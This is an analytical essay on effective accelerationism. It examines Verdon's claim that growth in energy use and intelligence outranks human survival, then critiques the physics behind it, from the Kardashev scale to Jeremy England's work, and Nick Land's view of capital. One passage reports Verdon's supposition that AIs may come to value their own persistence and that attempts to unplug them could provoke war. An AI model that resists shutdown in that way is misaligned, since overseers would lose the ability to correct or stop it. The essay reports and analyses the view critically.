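# Effective accelerationism and the claim that growth in energy use and intelligence outranks human survival

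## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement and online label whose followers call for the fastest possible technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, started it with a few online friends in 2022 and introduced it that May in a Twitter post, which The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes. E/acc shares neither the aims nor the methods of the violent far-right movement also called accelerationism, whose members want to bring down society through terrorism and build white ethnostates.

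Many people who like technology want much of what e/acc's followers ask for, such as free markets and light regulation of AI. The founders' reasons for wanting these things are less common, and a simple choice illustrates them.

### One choice and four claims

Suppose there are only two possible futures, and we have to decide which is better. In the first, machines far more intelligent than any human capture half the Sun's energy output, and no people are left. In the second, ten billion people live long and good lives on ten times the energy humanity uses now, but civilization never achieves anything much grander.

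In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (2026), the physicist Steve Hsu put nearly this question to Verdon. He asked how Verdon would answer someone who accepts that the universe may tend towards greater intelligence, but who is attached to humans as they are and thinks nothing could make up for losing them. Verdon replied that evolution has bred such attachments into everyone, that one has to view the contest impartially from outside, and that lifelike matter of any kind is rare and precious. He then lost his train of thought and asked Hsu to repeat the question. Later he said that growth "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind", which avoids the choice. His replies combine several beliefs that are easier to judge separately.

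The growth claim is that physics, evolution or markets push towards more energy use, complexity or intelligence. Beff Jezos gives a strong form of it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founding notes of 2022, where he writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and turns it into more entropy. For the part about markets, he draws on Nick Land, a British philosopher who describes capital as a kind of intelligence. The growth claim is only a description, so a person can accept it and still dread the outcome without contradiction, as Hsu's imagined objector does.

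Substrate neutrality is the view that a mind's worth does not depend on whether it runs on biology or on machines. It gives human minds the same worth as machine minds of the same kind, so killing eight billion people to make room for machines would be as bad as destroying eight billion such machine minds. A commenter in the discussion *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, calls it "horrifically disingenuous" to infer from someone's belief in machine minds that the person would accept a murderous AI. The commenter is right that this conclusion does not follow. Jezos does go a little further than neutrality, though, when he writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Someone could be neutral about the worth of minds and still be loyal to humanity, just as a mother can believe that all children matter equally and still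 save her own first.

The same commenter thinks the real dividing line is trust in markets. This trust is the harmony claim, the prediction that growth and human survival will not conflict because markets and competition will produce AI that is good for people. Verdon defends a version of it to Hsu. He argues that people, companies and nations are very different sorts of agent, and that capitalism already lets them trade in a way that turns greed into "emergent altruism". He expects something similar between humans and machines, but warns that if AIs come to care about their own persistence, people who want to unplug them and bomb the data centers may bring about the war they fear.

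A person can hold the harmony claim and care only about people. Techno-optimism, the view that faster technological progress is good because it improves human lives, requires no other value. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published its best-known statement in 2023. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *what is up with e acc*, says most of the movement thinks this way. They expect AI to lengthen and improve lives, and they see a ban on AI as similar to a ban on penicillin. A reply disagrees, saying that many of them talk more openly about AI as humanity's successor.

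The two kinds of accelerationist are hard to tell apart because, as long as both expect people and machines to get along, they support the same laws and products. Their positions would differ only if that forecast proved wrong. The choice above therefore rules out a future with both the machines and the people, because someone who answers "but we can have both" is predicting what will happen without saying which matters more.

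The ranking claim is the value judgement that growth in energy use, complexity or intelligence matters more than human survival where the two conflict. It does not follow from the other claims, even taken together. Someone could believe that the universe drives towards intelligence, that silicon minds have full moral status, and that markets will very probably keep the peace between them and humans, yet still side with humans if that peace broke down. Persuading that person of the ranking claim would require a further premise about what makes a future good.

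Verdon offers something close to such a premise. He tells Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, so energy capture is a better measure of a civilization's progress than happiness. He also calls more intelligence for civilization "the ultimate good". If that is the only measure, the first future is better. It is less clear whether he would accept that conclusion, given how he answered Hsu.

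Picking the first future doesn't quite prove that someone accepts the ranking claim either. A utilitarian who accepts substrate neutrality might pick it because she imagines the machines to be numerous and very happy. She would change her mind if she learned that they feel nothing, since her reason was their welfare. Someone who values growth in energy use or intelligence for its own sake would have no such reason to switch. The founding notes partly avoid this test with another prediction, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences will lose out in competition to conscious ones.

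### Entropy, free energy and dissipation

Verdon builds the growth claim on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and a kitchen freezer is enough to explain the vocabulary.

The molecules in liquid water can take an enormous number of different arrangements. In ice they sit in a lattice, which allows far fewer. Entropy measures this number on a logarithmic scale, S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant of nature, so water loses entropy as it freezes. The second law of thermodynamics states that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Water in a freezer can lose entropy without breaking this law because it is not isolated. The freezer uses electricity to move heat from the water into the room, and this raises the room's entropy by more than the water's falls.

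Freezing a kilogram of water requires removing about 334,000 joules of heat at 273 kelvin (0°C). At a steady temperature, the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature, so the water loses about 1,220 joules per kelvin. If the freezer's motor uses 166,000 joules of electricity, that energy and the heat from the water leave the back of the freezer as 500,000 joules of heat. In a kitchen at 293 kelvin, this raises the room's entropy by about 1,700 joules per kelvin. The water becomes more orderly, but the room's disorder increases by more, so total entropy rises by about 480 joules per kelvin. The motor must use at least about 24,500 joules, because with any less the total entropy would fall, which is impossible.

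The electricity that ran the freezer could have turned a fan or lifted a weight. All of that energy still exists, but once it has spread through the kitchen air as slight warmth, it can do almost no work. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature, it is F = U − TS, where U is the total energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy. (Verdon's shorthand for Hsu, "energy minus entropy", leaves out the temperature, so the units do not match.) Dissipation is the conversion of free energy into heat, which raises total entropy. The freezer dissipated 166,000 joules of free energy in making a tray of ice.

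Living bodies and industry work the same way. Bodies take in free energy as food or sunlight, keep themselves in order, and give off heat. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) treats both manufacturing and computing as operations that set matter to a chosen state. Each operation lowers the entropy of the matter, and when the process runs steadily, that entropy leaves as heat.

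The second law, then, allows cells and cities to exist, but that is far from enough to support the growth claim. An unplugged freezer also obeys the law, which fixes the direction in which total entropy can change but not the rate. The law also gives no reason to expect freezers to exist at all. Getting from thermodynamics to the growth claim requires a further reason why matter in a flow of energy should arrange itself to dissipate more of that energy. Jezos looks for that reason in the work of the physicist Jeremy England.

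### The Kardashev scale

For a measure of growth, Verdon turns to astronomy. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev drew up his scale in 1964 while estimating, as Gurses explains, how much power an alien civilization could put into a radio transmitter. A Type I civilization used about as much power as humanity did then, 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization used the output of its star, and a Type III civilization had energy on the scale of its galaxy. Carl Sagan thought the gaps too wide to be useful and in 1973 proposed decimal steps between the types, in a passage that Ćirković (2016), in *Kardashev's Classification at 50+*, reprints. The formula that goes with his proposal is

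K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the civilization's power in watts. Type I now means 10¹⁶ watts, well above Kardashev's own figure, and Type II means 10²⁶.

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts (Gurses gets 1.9 × 10¹³ from the world's energy supply in 2025). The logarithm of 2 × 10¹³ is 13.3. Subtracting 6 gives 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives a K of about 0.73.

Because the scale is logarithmic, a small change in K represents a large change in power. K rises by one when log₁₀ P rises by ten, which means multiplying P by ten billion. Doubling the world's energy use would add only 0.03 to K. Humanity's power has grown about fivefold since Kardashev's estimate, which raised K from 0.66 to 0.73. Type I would take 500 times the present power, a level *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) projects for around 2500 if growth continues at its current rate. Type II would take five trillion times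 the present power.

Waste heat from energy use also warms the planet. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) roughly estimates the warming by dividing a civilization's power by the surface area of its planet. For a Type I civilization on Earth, the result is about 20 watts per square meter, or about five times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The figure would be lower if much of the power came from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, or if much of the industry moved into space. Still, people living on the planet have reason to care how their civilization moves up the scale, and K alone doesn't measure that.

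Ćirković stresses that Kardashev's scale was a practical guide to what astronomers might detect. An astronomer looking for a distant civilization can ignore what its inhabitants do with their power and whether they enjoy it, so Kardashev's work is not at fault for leaving these out. Verdon uses the scale for much more than detection. He advises a young listener to "follow the Kardashev gradient" in choosing a career, and he presents the scale to Hsu as his one metric of progress applied to a whole civilization.

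K gives some odd results as a measure of progress. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) points out that a civilization which wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that puts the same power into sophisticated computation. Energy use can be a very poor guide to intelligence. By Gurses's figures, data centers account for only about 0.7% of humanity's energy supply, even after counting the fuel that power stations lose in making their electricity. Verdon seems to see the difficulty, since he wants to raise both the wattage of civilization and the intelligence it gets per watt, and K covers only the first. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) puts all life on Earth at K = 0.89, which is about forty times the power of human industry, and most of that power belongs to organisms with little or no intelligence.

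K also doesn't depend on who uses the power. At 2 × 10¹³ watts, K is 0.73 whether some eight billion people share the power equally, at about 2,500 watts each, one person owns all of it, or machines use it on a planet where everyone has died. In the two futures at the start, the machines around the Sun use 2 × 10²⁶ watts, which gives a K of 2.03, and the ten billion people use 2 × 10¹⁴ watts, which gives 0.83. If the people were around the Sun using the larger amount and the machines were on Earth using the smaller, the two values would be the same.

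## Energy theories of life and evolution, 1886 to 2021

The second law of thermodynamics allows freezers and cities to exist but gives no reason to expect them. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann touched on a possible reason in an 1886 Vienna lecture on the law. He argued that living things are in "a struggle for entropy", which becomes available as energy passes from the hot Sun to the cold Earth. He said they do not compete for raw materials, because air, water and soil are plentiful, or for energy as such, because every object around them is full of heat that they cannot put to work.

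The phrase sounds odd because organisms keep their own entropy low, but it makes more sense given the rule from the freezer example, that a change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. A joule of heat leaving a body at 5,800 kelvin, about the temperature of the Sun's surface, lowers that body's entropy by 0.00017 joules per kelvin. When the same joule warms something on Earth at 290 kelvin, it raises that thing's entropy by 0.0034 joules per kelvin, twenty times as much. Because of this difference, a leaf can build sugar, which is more orderly than the air and water it came from, while total entropy still rises. Boltzmann thought that plants spread their leaves to use as much as they can of the energy flowing from the Sun to the Earth, and that animals then fight over what the plants produce. But he gave this only a few sentences in a lecture mostly about molecules, and he gave no argument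 that competition increases the total flow of energy.

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American scientist Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection can increase the total flow of energy through living things. When species compete for the same energy, those that are better at capturing it and directing it towards their own survival become more common, but this only moves energy from one species to another. If some energy is going unused, such as sunlight falling on bare rock, a species that can live there takes nothing from the others. Natural selection will therefore preserve that species, and the total flow will rise.

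The flow of energy can also rise without any increase in living matter, if the matter circulates faster. The United States at that time grew about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for 105 million people. Lotka imagined farmers making crops grow twice as fast and harvesting twice a year. The fields would hold no more crops at any moment, but they could feed twice as many people. He concluded that natural selection tends to make the energy flow through the living world as large as the constraints on it allow.

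Lotka cautioned that selection can act only on the variants that turn up, so a tendency of selection is not automatically a tendency of evolution. He thought suitable variants would probably appear sooner or later, but admitted that nobody knew enough about where variation came from. He also expected selection to favor economy when energy is scarce. He did not specify the "constraints", which is a large gap because almost any outcome fits a principle of maximum flow if the constraints can be anything. He called the result preliminary and offered no measurements apart from the arithmetic about crops.

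Some later admirers of Lotka have made bolder claims. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics guarantees that an organism without available energy will die, but not that one with more energy will leave more offspring. That depends on how hard the energy is to get and what the organism does with it. A bird that shivers through the night uses more energy than its neighbor in a well-lined nest, with no benefit. Sloths use very little energy and have done well for millions of years.

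### Maximum power

In 1955, the ecologist Howard Odum and his coauthor Richard Pinkerton tried to explain why living things waste so much of the energy they take in. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) traces their work to Odum's puzzlement at the low efficiency of photosynthesis. Odum and Pinkerton's answer starts with a falling basket of rocks that lifts a basket of coal over a pulley. If the coal weighs almost as much as the rocks, hardly any energy is wasted, but the coal rises slowly. If there is very little coal, it rises quickly, but most of the energy turns into heat when the rocks hit the ground.

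Power is energy per unit of time, so useful power is greatest when the coal has an intermediate weight. If x is the weight of the coal as a fraction of the weight of the rocks, and the speed is proportional to the difference between the two weights, then useful power is proportional to x(1 − x). This is 0.09 when x is 0.1 or 0.9, and it peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5. At that point, half of the energy does useful work and half becomes heat.

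Odum came to call the general idea the maximum power principle. It holds that the systems that prevail in competition run at maximum power, and he applied it to cells, forests, economies and stars. The 50% figure depends on speed being proportional to the difference in weight, as it roughly is when there is a lot of drag. With an ideal frictionless pulley that starts from rest, the best load is about 62% of the falling weight. In both cases there is a trade-off between speed and efficiency, which shows why a successful organism need not be efficient.

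It is harder to show that evolution or competition pushes real systems to the peak. Hall, who supports the principle, concedes that Odum never really tested it and sometimes said that a direct test might be impossible. Hall and two colleagues later measured photosynthesis and respiration in a forest in Puerto Rico. As they had predicted, the trees' net production peaked partway up the mountain, because heat made the trees respire more lower down and clouds blocked the light higher up. But the heat and clouds would produce this pattern whether or not selection maximizes power. The ecologist John DeLong came closer to a test. He reported in 2008 that the principle predicts which species wins in two-species competition experiments. Lotka's argument fits these conditions best, since the rivals feed on the same supply.

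Hall and McWhirter also point to history. A man pushing a lever delivers about 0.05 horsepower, a steam engine of 1800 delivered 40, and a nuclear power station of 1970 about 1.5 million. The trend is hard to dispute, but it shows that people wanted to use more energy and found ways to do so, and it would look the same without a principle of nature behind it.

Bacteria, mice and elephants have coexisted for a very long time, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that the most powerful organisms take over. James Brown, Hall and Richard Sibly offered an explanation in 2018. Small organisms produce new biomass faster for their weight but live shorter lives. The two effects roughly cancel, so each species passes on about the same energy per gram to its offspring over a generation. No species then has a lasting advantage from its size or metabolic rate.

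Odum drew different advice from the principle at different times. In the 1960s, when fossil fuels seemed abundant, he thought the United States should not stop competing to use them. Near the end of his life he expected fuels to run short, and argued for investment in education and in infrastructure that needs little energy. His advice was consistent, because he believed the constraints had changed. But a principle that can support growth in one period and thrift in the next is much weaker than a constant drive towards more energy use.

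### White's energy theory of culture

The anthropologist Leslie White had already applied a similar idea to human societies in 1943. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, quotes White's later wording of his law: other things being equal, culture evolves as people harness more energy per person each year, or as their tools use that energy more efficiently. White shortened this to E × T → C, where E is the energy per person, T is the efficiency of the tools, C is the level of cultural development and the arrow means "produces". The formula is a summary, since White had no unit for measuring C.

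White's evidence was the broad course of history. Foragers relied on their own muscles, farmers added crops and animals, and industrial societies added coal and oil, and societies became larger and more elaborate at each stage. Marshall Sahlins, who had studied under White, objected that the shift from foraging to farming doesn't fit White's law, which is about energy per person. Farming raised the total energy people captured because it fed many more of them, but their main source of mechanical power was still the human body, so the amount per person hardly changed.

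Even where energy use and complexity rise together, it is hard to tell which causes which. *Culture and Energy Usage*, an encyclopedia article, treats this as the central problem for energy theories of culture. Coal lay under Britain throughout its history, but people needed pumps, canals and customers before they could burn much of it. Those came partly from culture, so cultural change must sometimes increase energy use, whereas White's formula has energy use driving cultural change.

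### Maximum entropy production

Maximum power is easily confused with maximum entropy production, the principle that a system with a steady supply of energy and many possible ways to behave will settle into whichever way produces entropy fastest. A barn fire turns a winter's hay into heat within an hour. Horses take months to eat the same hay, but they plough fields and raise foals with the energy. The fire produces entropy faster, while the horses produce more useful power. Hall and McWhirter think natural selection acts on useful power, and that high entropy production is only a by-product.

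The best-known evidence for the principle comes from studies of climate. In 1975 the climate scientist Garth Paltridge noticed that he could describe the Earth's climate fairly well by assuming that it maximizes entropy production. Winds and currents carry heat from the tropics to the poles, and each joule produces more entropy when the temperature difference is larger. But moving heat also shrinks that difference. If no heat moved, or if so much moved that the poles became as warm as the tropics, the flow would produce no entropy. The maximum lies between these extremes, and the real climate is fairly close to it. Ralph Lorenz and colleagues found in 2001 that the same assumption works reasonably well for Saturn's moon Titan.

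Maximum entropy production fails as a general law in cases as simple as an electric circuit. When a current of four amperes enters two parallel resistors, one of one ohm and one of three, three amperes flow through the smaller resistor and one through the larger, producing 12 watts of heat in total. If all four amperes went through the larger resistor, it would produce 48 watts. Current divides in the way that produces the least heat, and at a fixed temperature that also means the least entropy. Defenders of maximum entropy production reply that it is meant for systems far from equilibrium, with more freedom than a pair of resistors. Roderick Dewar published a derivation for such systems in 2005, but in 2007 Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker found an error that invalidates it.

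The principle of maximum entropy production is a useful guide to some flows, such as planetary winds, but nobody has shown that it holds for matter in general. Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, argues that Lotka's principle leads to maximum entropy production only under stringent extra conditions, and that under different conditions it leads to minimum entropy production. Researchers have not agreed on which principle guides evolution. A presentation by Hall and McWhirter lists eight candidates, including minimum entropy production, maximum power and maximum efficiency.

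Some scientists still want to derive evolution from the second law. Annila and Baverstock (2026), in *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, propose that flows of energy select the mechanisms that bring about balance in the least time. But they also describe the path of evolution as profoundly unpredictable, even chaotic, so accepting their theory gives no grounds to predict that evolution leads to greater intelligence.

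### The Jarzynski equality and the Crooks theorem

The founding notes of e/acc rely on more recent physics, which describes systems small enough for heat to jostle. For example, a physicist can grip the ends of a folded strand of RNA, called a hairpin, with laser beams, pull it open, and measure the work. The amount of work varies slightly from pull to pull, even when the lasers move in exactly the same way, because water molecules constantly knock the strand.

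In 1997 Christopher Jarzynski found an exact rule for such experiments:

⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩ = exp(−ΔF/kT)

W is the work done on the molecule in one pull, T is the water's temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant. The product kT, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, is a natural unit for the energy of molecular knocks. ΔF is the difference in free energy between the open and the folded molecule, each in equilibrium. The angle brackets mean an average over many pulls that all start from equilibrium.

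Gavin Crooks published a more detailed relation in 1999:

P_F(W) / P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT]

P_F(W) is the probability that pulling the molecule open takes work W. P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse process, in which the lasers retrace their path and let the molecule fold, gives back the same amount. Strictly, both are probability densities. W − ΔF is the work beyond what the change in free energy requires, and it is dissipated.

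Suppose ΔF is 50 kT and a pull takes 60 kT, so 10 kT is lost. Pulls that take 60 kT are then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as common as refoldings that give 60 kT back. At 50 kT, the two are equally common, and a film of the event would look equally natural in either direction. Everyday events are far from that balance. Lifting a paper clip by a centimeter takes more than 10¹⁶ kT, so if even a small part of that turns to heat, nobody will ever see the process run backwards.

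Jarzynski's rule can be derived from Crooks's by multiplying both sides of Crooks's rule by P_R(−W) and by exp[−(W − ΔF)/kT], then summing over all values of W. The probabilities P_R sum to one, so the average of exp[−(W − ΔF)/kT] is also one, which is Jarzynski's rule rearranged. Jarzynski's rule implies that the average work can never be less than ΔF, a form of the second law.

Individual pulls can still take less work than ΔF. For example, ΔF is zero for a process that looks the same in reverse. If each run of that process either uses 1 kT of energy or gives back 1 kT, the relations require 73% of the runs to use energy and 27% to give it back, for an average use of 0.46 kT. Experimenters have since confirmed both relations by pulling on RNA, and physicists don't seriously dispute them.

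The exponential in Crooks's theorem compares an event with the same event run backwards. It doesn't compare two different futures, so it can't by itself support the claim in Beff Jezos's notes that the universe exponentially favors the future with more energy capture. Jeremy England tried to get closer to a comparison between futures.

### England's bound on the cost of replication

England's *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013) applied the link between heat and irreversibility to things that copy themselves. A bacterium in warm broth divides in about 20 minutes. In the reverse process, one of the two cells would break down into the food it came from, which is possible in principle but extremely unlikely. The less likely the reversal, the more entropy the division has to produce.

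For a population of replicators, England derived

q/kT + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here q is the heat a replicator gives off in making one copy, and Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy, in units of k. Each replicator copies itself at rate g, and a copy turns back into its ingredients at rate δ. If copying is 22,000 times as fast as reverting, ln(g/δ) is 10, so each copy must produce at least ten units of entropy.

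England's bound sets a minimum on the heat a replicator gives off, and giving off more than the minimum doesn't make it grow faster. For example, two replicators might revert at the same rate and leave their internal entropy unchanged. One gives off 10 kT per copy and copies itself 1,000 times as fast as it reverts, which requires at least 6.9 kT. The other gives off 20 kT per copy but copies itself only twice as fast as it reverts, which requires at least 0.7 kT. Both obey the bound, and the one that gives off less heat per copy quickly takes over. Its descendants soon give off more heat in total because there are so many more of them, so the extra heat is a result of their success and doesn't explain it.

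England claims only that a replicator that dissipates more has "the potential" to grow faster, because its maximum growth rate is higher. He also points out that a replicator can reduce the dissipation it needs by being simpler and more fragile. RNA breaks down far more readily than DNA. For a simple RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour, he estimates a minimum of 7 kilocalories per mole, which is within the roughly 10 that the reaction releases. DNA copying itself by the same reaction at the same speed would need 16, which is more than the reaction supplies. England suggests this as one reason RNA might have come first. The result counts against reading the bound as a push towards durable, complicated things.

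One of his estimates is for the bacterium *E. coli*. A cell contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, and each would take around 600 years to break on its own in water. England used the chance of all of them breaking within one division to calculate a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. Real cells growing at full speed give off 220 kT per bond, less than six times that minimum. England writes that the second law might still allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same amount of heat, and that the speed of its molecular machinery is more likely than heat to limit its growth.

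Other physicists took the work seriously. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's basic relation by a different route and judged that his approach rests on credible physical principles. The most damaging criticism came later from Kolchinsky, a physicist who uses the same methods. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that the bound cannot relate these two rates, which are the ones biologists care about.

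His argument depends on the meaning of δ, which England defines as the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients. If a molecule forms mainly with the help of an existing copy, the laws of thermodynamics require that it also turns back mainly with the help of another copy. Each molecule then reverts faster as the population grows, so the formula has no fixed δ to use. Real replicators usually decay in some other way. RNA in water breaks into waste products, and bacteria die and leave debris. These processes are separate from copying, and no general law connects their speed to the heat that copying gives off.

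When Kolchinsky applied the bound using the real death rate of *E. coli*, about one cell in 2,000 per generation, the minimum fell to 7.6 kT for an entire cell. By England's estimates, a dividing cell produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ kT, more than 40 billion times as much. So the factor of six depends on using the chance that every peptide bond breaks at once, which is not how bacteria die. If Kolchinsky is right, we can learn almost nothing about how fast a cell could grow from the amount of heat it gives off.

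### Dissipative adaptation

England's bound concerns one process and its reverse. In 2015 he proposed a broader hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, in *Nature Nanotechnology*. According to this hypothesis, matter driven by an energy source tends, under some conditions, to settle into structures with a history of absorbing and dissipating that energy.

Molecular collisions keep randomly rearranging a clump of particles in a bath of fixed temperature. If something also shakes the clump in a regular rhythm, some rearrangements happen while it is absorbing a lot of energy from the shaking, and most of that energy soon escapes as heat. A change that gives off a lot of heat is hard to undo, so such changes should accumulate.

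The mathematics compares two possible futures directly. Suppose the clump starts in arrangement A and could end in B or in C. If the shaking looks the same when run backwards, then the ratio of the probability of reaching B to the probability of reaching C is

exp[−(E_B − E_C)/kT] × P(B→A)/P(C→A) × ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_C / ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩_B

E_B and E_C are the energies of the two arrangements. The one with lower energy has an advantage, as it would without any shaking. P(B→A) and P(C→A) are the chances of returning to A from B and from C, which partly reflect how easy the routes are to travel. W is the work absorbed on the way, and each pair of brackets is an average over the routes to B or to C. If every route to B absorbs 10 kT, the routes to C absorb nothing, and everything else is equal, B is about 22,000 times as likely as C.

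This apparent exponential preference for energy capture is fragile. If half of the routes to B absorb nothing and the other half absorb 20 kT, the average work is still 10 kT, but the average of exp(−W/kT) is about one half, so B is only twice as likely as C. Other factors are rarely equal, either. If getting back to A from B is 22,000 times harder than from C, the original advantage disappears.

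The word "history" in the hypothesis matters too, because matter can end up in a certain shape by absorbing a lot of energy once, then absorb very little from then on. For example, a singer can shatter a wine glass by holding the note at which it rings. The glass absorbs a lot of energy and changes in a way that is very hard to reverse, but the pieces no longer ring at that note.

England's group published two sets of simulations in 2017. In one, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that could form and break bonds while a force pushed on them in a steady rhythm. As dissipative adaptation predicts, the particles tended to form structures that resonated with the rhythm, and the extra work these structures absorbed helped keep them in place.

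Jordan Horowitz and England simulated a soup of 25 chemicals with randomly chosen reactions, in which only rare mixtures could draw strongly on outside sources of energy. The soup ended up in unusual mixtures more often than chance would suggest, but while some drew on the outside sources exceptionally strongly, others did so exceptionally weakly. Michael Lässig, a physicist at the University of Cologne, told *Quanta Magazine* that the study was pioneering, but that it was too early to say whether a result from one small system would generalize.

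In a 2018 paper, Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes objected to the wider idea that life functions better when it dissipates more energy. In their models of molecular motors, daily biological clocks and sensory adaptation in cells, more dissipation made each perform worse under some conditions.

### Low rattling

By 2021 England and his collaborators were predicting something different. Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues published a paper in *Science* whose title begins with the words *Low rattling*. They proposed that a driven system spends most of its time in arrangements where the drive shakes it least randomly. For many messy systems they expect, approximately,

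p(x) ∝ exp[−γR(x)]

where p(x) is the probability of finding the system in arrangement x and γ is a constant, usually close to one. R(x) is the "rattling", a logarithmic measure of how large and how random the system's movements are in that arrangement. In the simplest case, with γ equal to one and movement along a single line, an arrangement that jitters a tenth as much is ten times as likely.

Sand on a vibrating metal plate bounces away from the places that shake hardest and collects along the lines where the plate is still. No force pulls it towards those lines, but once there it tends to stay.

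The team tested the idea with small robots that can flap two arms but can barely move by themselves. They put three inside a ring, where the robots bumped into each other. When the arms flapped in a regular pattern, the robots kept falling into a few orderly "dances", and the rattling formula predicted fairly well which ones. A different flapping pattern led to different dances, and adding randomness broke up the order.

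The formula doesn't include the amount of energy absorbed. An arrangement can have low rattling because it absorbs a lot of energy and moves in a smooth, repeating way, as the dancing robots do, or because the drive hardly affects it, as with the sand. England's later theory therefore gives no general reason to expect matter to capture more and more energy. The e/acc notes came out a year after the *Science* paper, but they cite only dissipative adaptation.

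England has also resisted attempts to draw a view of life's meaning from his work. In Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017), a futurist uses the theory of a fictional Jeremy England to argue that life needed no creator. The real England, an observant Jew who studies the Hebrew Bible, replied in *The Wall Street Journal* that physics is extremely useful for talking about the world but cannot cover everything that needs saying about human life. His 2013 paper gives a more technical reason for caution. Atoms don't come labeled as bacteria, so an observer must decide what counts as a copy before identifying anything as "self-replication". The same equations would apply whether a microbiologist counted cells in a flask of broth or a chemist counted molecules of carbon dioxide.

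## Nick Land's account of capital as an intelligence, 1990s to 2017

England's equations apply to bacteria, robots and sand, but contain nothing about money. The founders of e/acc turned to Nick Land for the part of their growth claim that concerns markets. Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998, thinks that capitalism is an artificial intelligence that is building itself, and that people are temporary parts of it. He doesn't promise that they will benefit from the process or even survive it.

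Land and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick around 1995, according to 421's *Nick Land*. Its members mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk novels, dance music and the occult. They liked to write theory as if it were science fiction, and Land used the word "hyperstition" to mean a fiction that makes itself come true. His essays from these years are full of viruses, vampires and killer robots, and they seldom state a premise, so readers have to work out the arguments for themselves.

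### Surplus energy and dissolving customs

Land's only academic monograph, *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), is about the French writer Georges Bataille. In *The Accursed Share* (1949), Bataille complained that economists study only scarcity. He argued that a household has too little and must economize, but life on Earth as a whole receives more energy from the Sun than it needs to survive. Lyddon writes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology* that Land repeatedly quoted Bataille's line that production always yields more energy than it requires. Bataille thought that living things use the surplus to grow while they have room and have to squander it when they run out, which is how he explained festivals, human sacrifice and war.

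Lotka expected natural selection to find a use for spare energy, whereas Bataille was interested in energy that has no use left. Bataille's claim that living things have to waste this surplus is doubtful, because when algae have filled a pond, the sunlight they can't use warms the water and leaves as heat. Land kept Bataille's more general idea that production needs no purpose outside itself and that its usefulness to people is incidental.

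Land's picture of capitalism comes from Gilles Deleuze, a philosopher, and Félix Guattari, a psychoanalyst. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) they describe capitalism as a force that dissolves fixed social forms. A peasant family might have worked the same field for centuries by custom, and owed duties to a lord in return. Once the field is for sale, the custom and the duties stop mattering, and the children are free to leave and have to look for paid work. Deleuze and Guattari call this "deterritorialization". They also describe a countermovement, in which capitalist societies revive old forms or build new ones, such as the nation, the police and the private family.

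In the passage that accelerationists quote most often, Deleuze and Guattari ask which path a revolutionary should take. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market. Deleuze and Guattari wonder whether it might be better to go further in the market's own direction and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They left the question open, and in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) they warned that tearing down every structure too fast can end in collapse. Land answers yes and drops the warning. He also rejects their hope that the process might lead somewhere beyond capitalism. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* explains that, in his view, capital has consumed every attempt to steer it there.

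### "Machinic Desire" and "Meltdown"

Land makes his own argument in "Machinic Desire" (1993), reprinted in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), the collection of his writings. The argument depends on two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback. When the room gets too warm, it turns the heating off, and the temperature returns to where it was. A microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, because each sound returns to the microphone louder than before, until it becomes a howl.

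Land reads Freud as mostly treating the mind like a thermostat that brings stimulation back down. He thinks this leaves out desires that grow as people feed them, such as addiction, and he counts the pursuit of profit among these. He asks what could be more impersonal than a capitalist striving to double $10 billion. He thinks "greed" is the wrong word for that effort because no personal need can explain it, and he sees the capitalist as a component in a circuit that turns money into more money.

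Land's central claim is that what looks to people like the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". The invader has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, the "human security system", which is Land's name for the states, families and personal identities that hold the existing order in place.

This makes more sense as a claim about expectations than as literal time travel, though Land sometimes seems to mean it literally. Investors fund what they think will be profitable, so if enough of them expect thinking machines, they will fund the laboratories and chip factories that produce them. Their expectations then help to cause the future they expect. But expectations can be wrong, so on this reading the invasion is not inevitable. In the 1840s British investors put fortunes into railway companies, many of whose lines nobody ever built.

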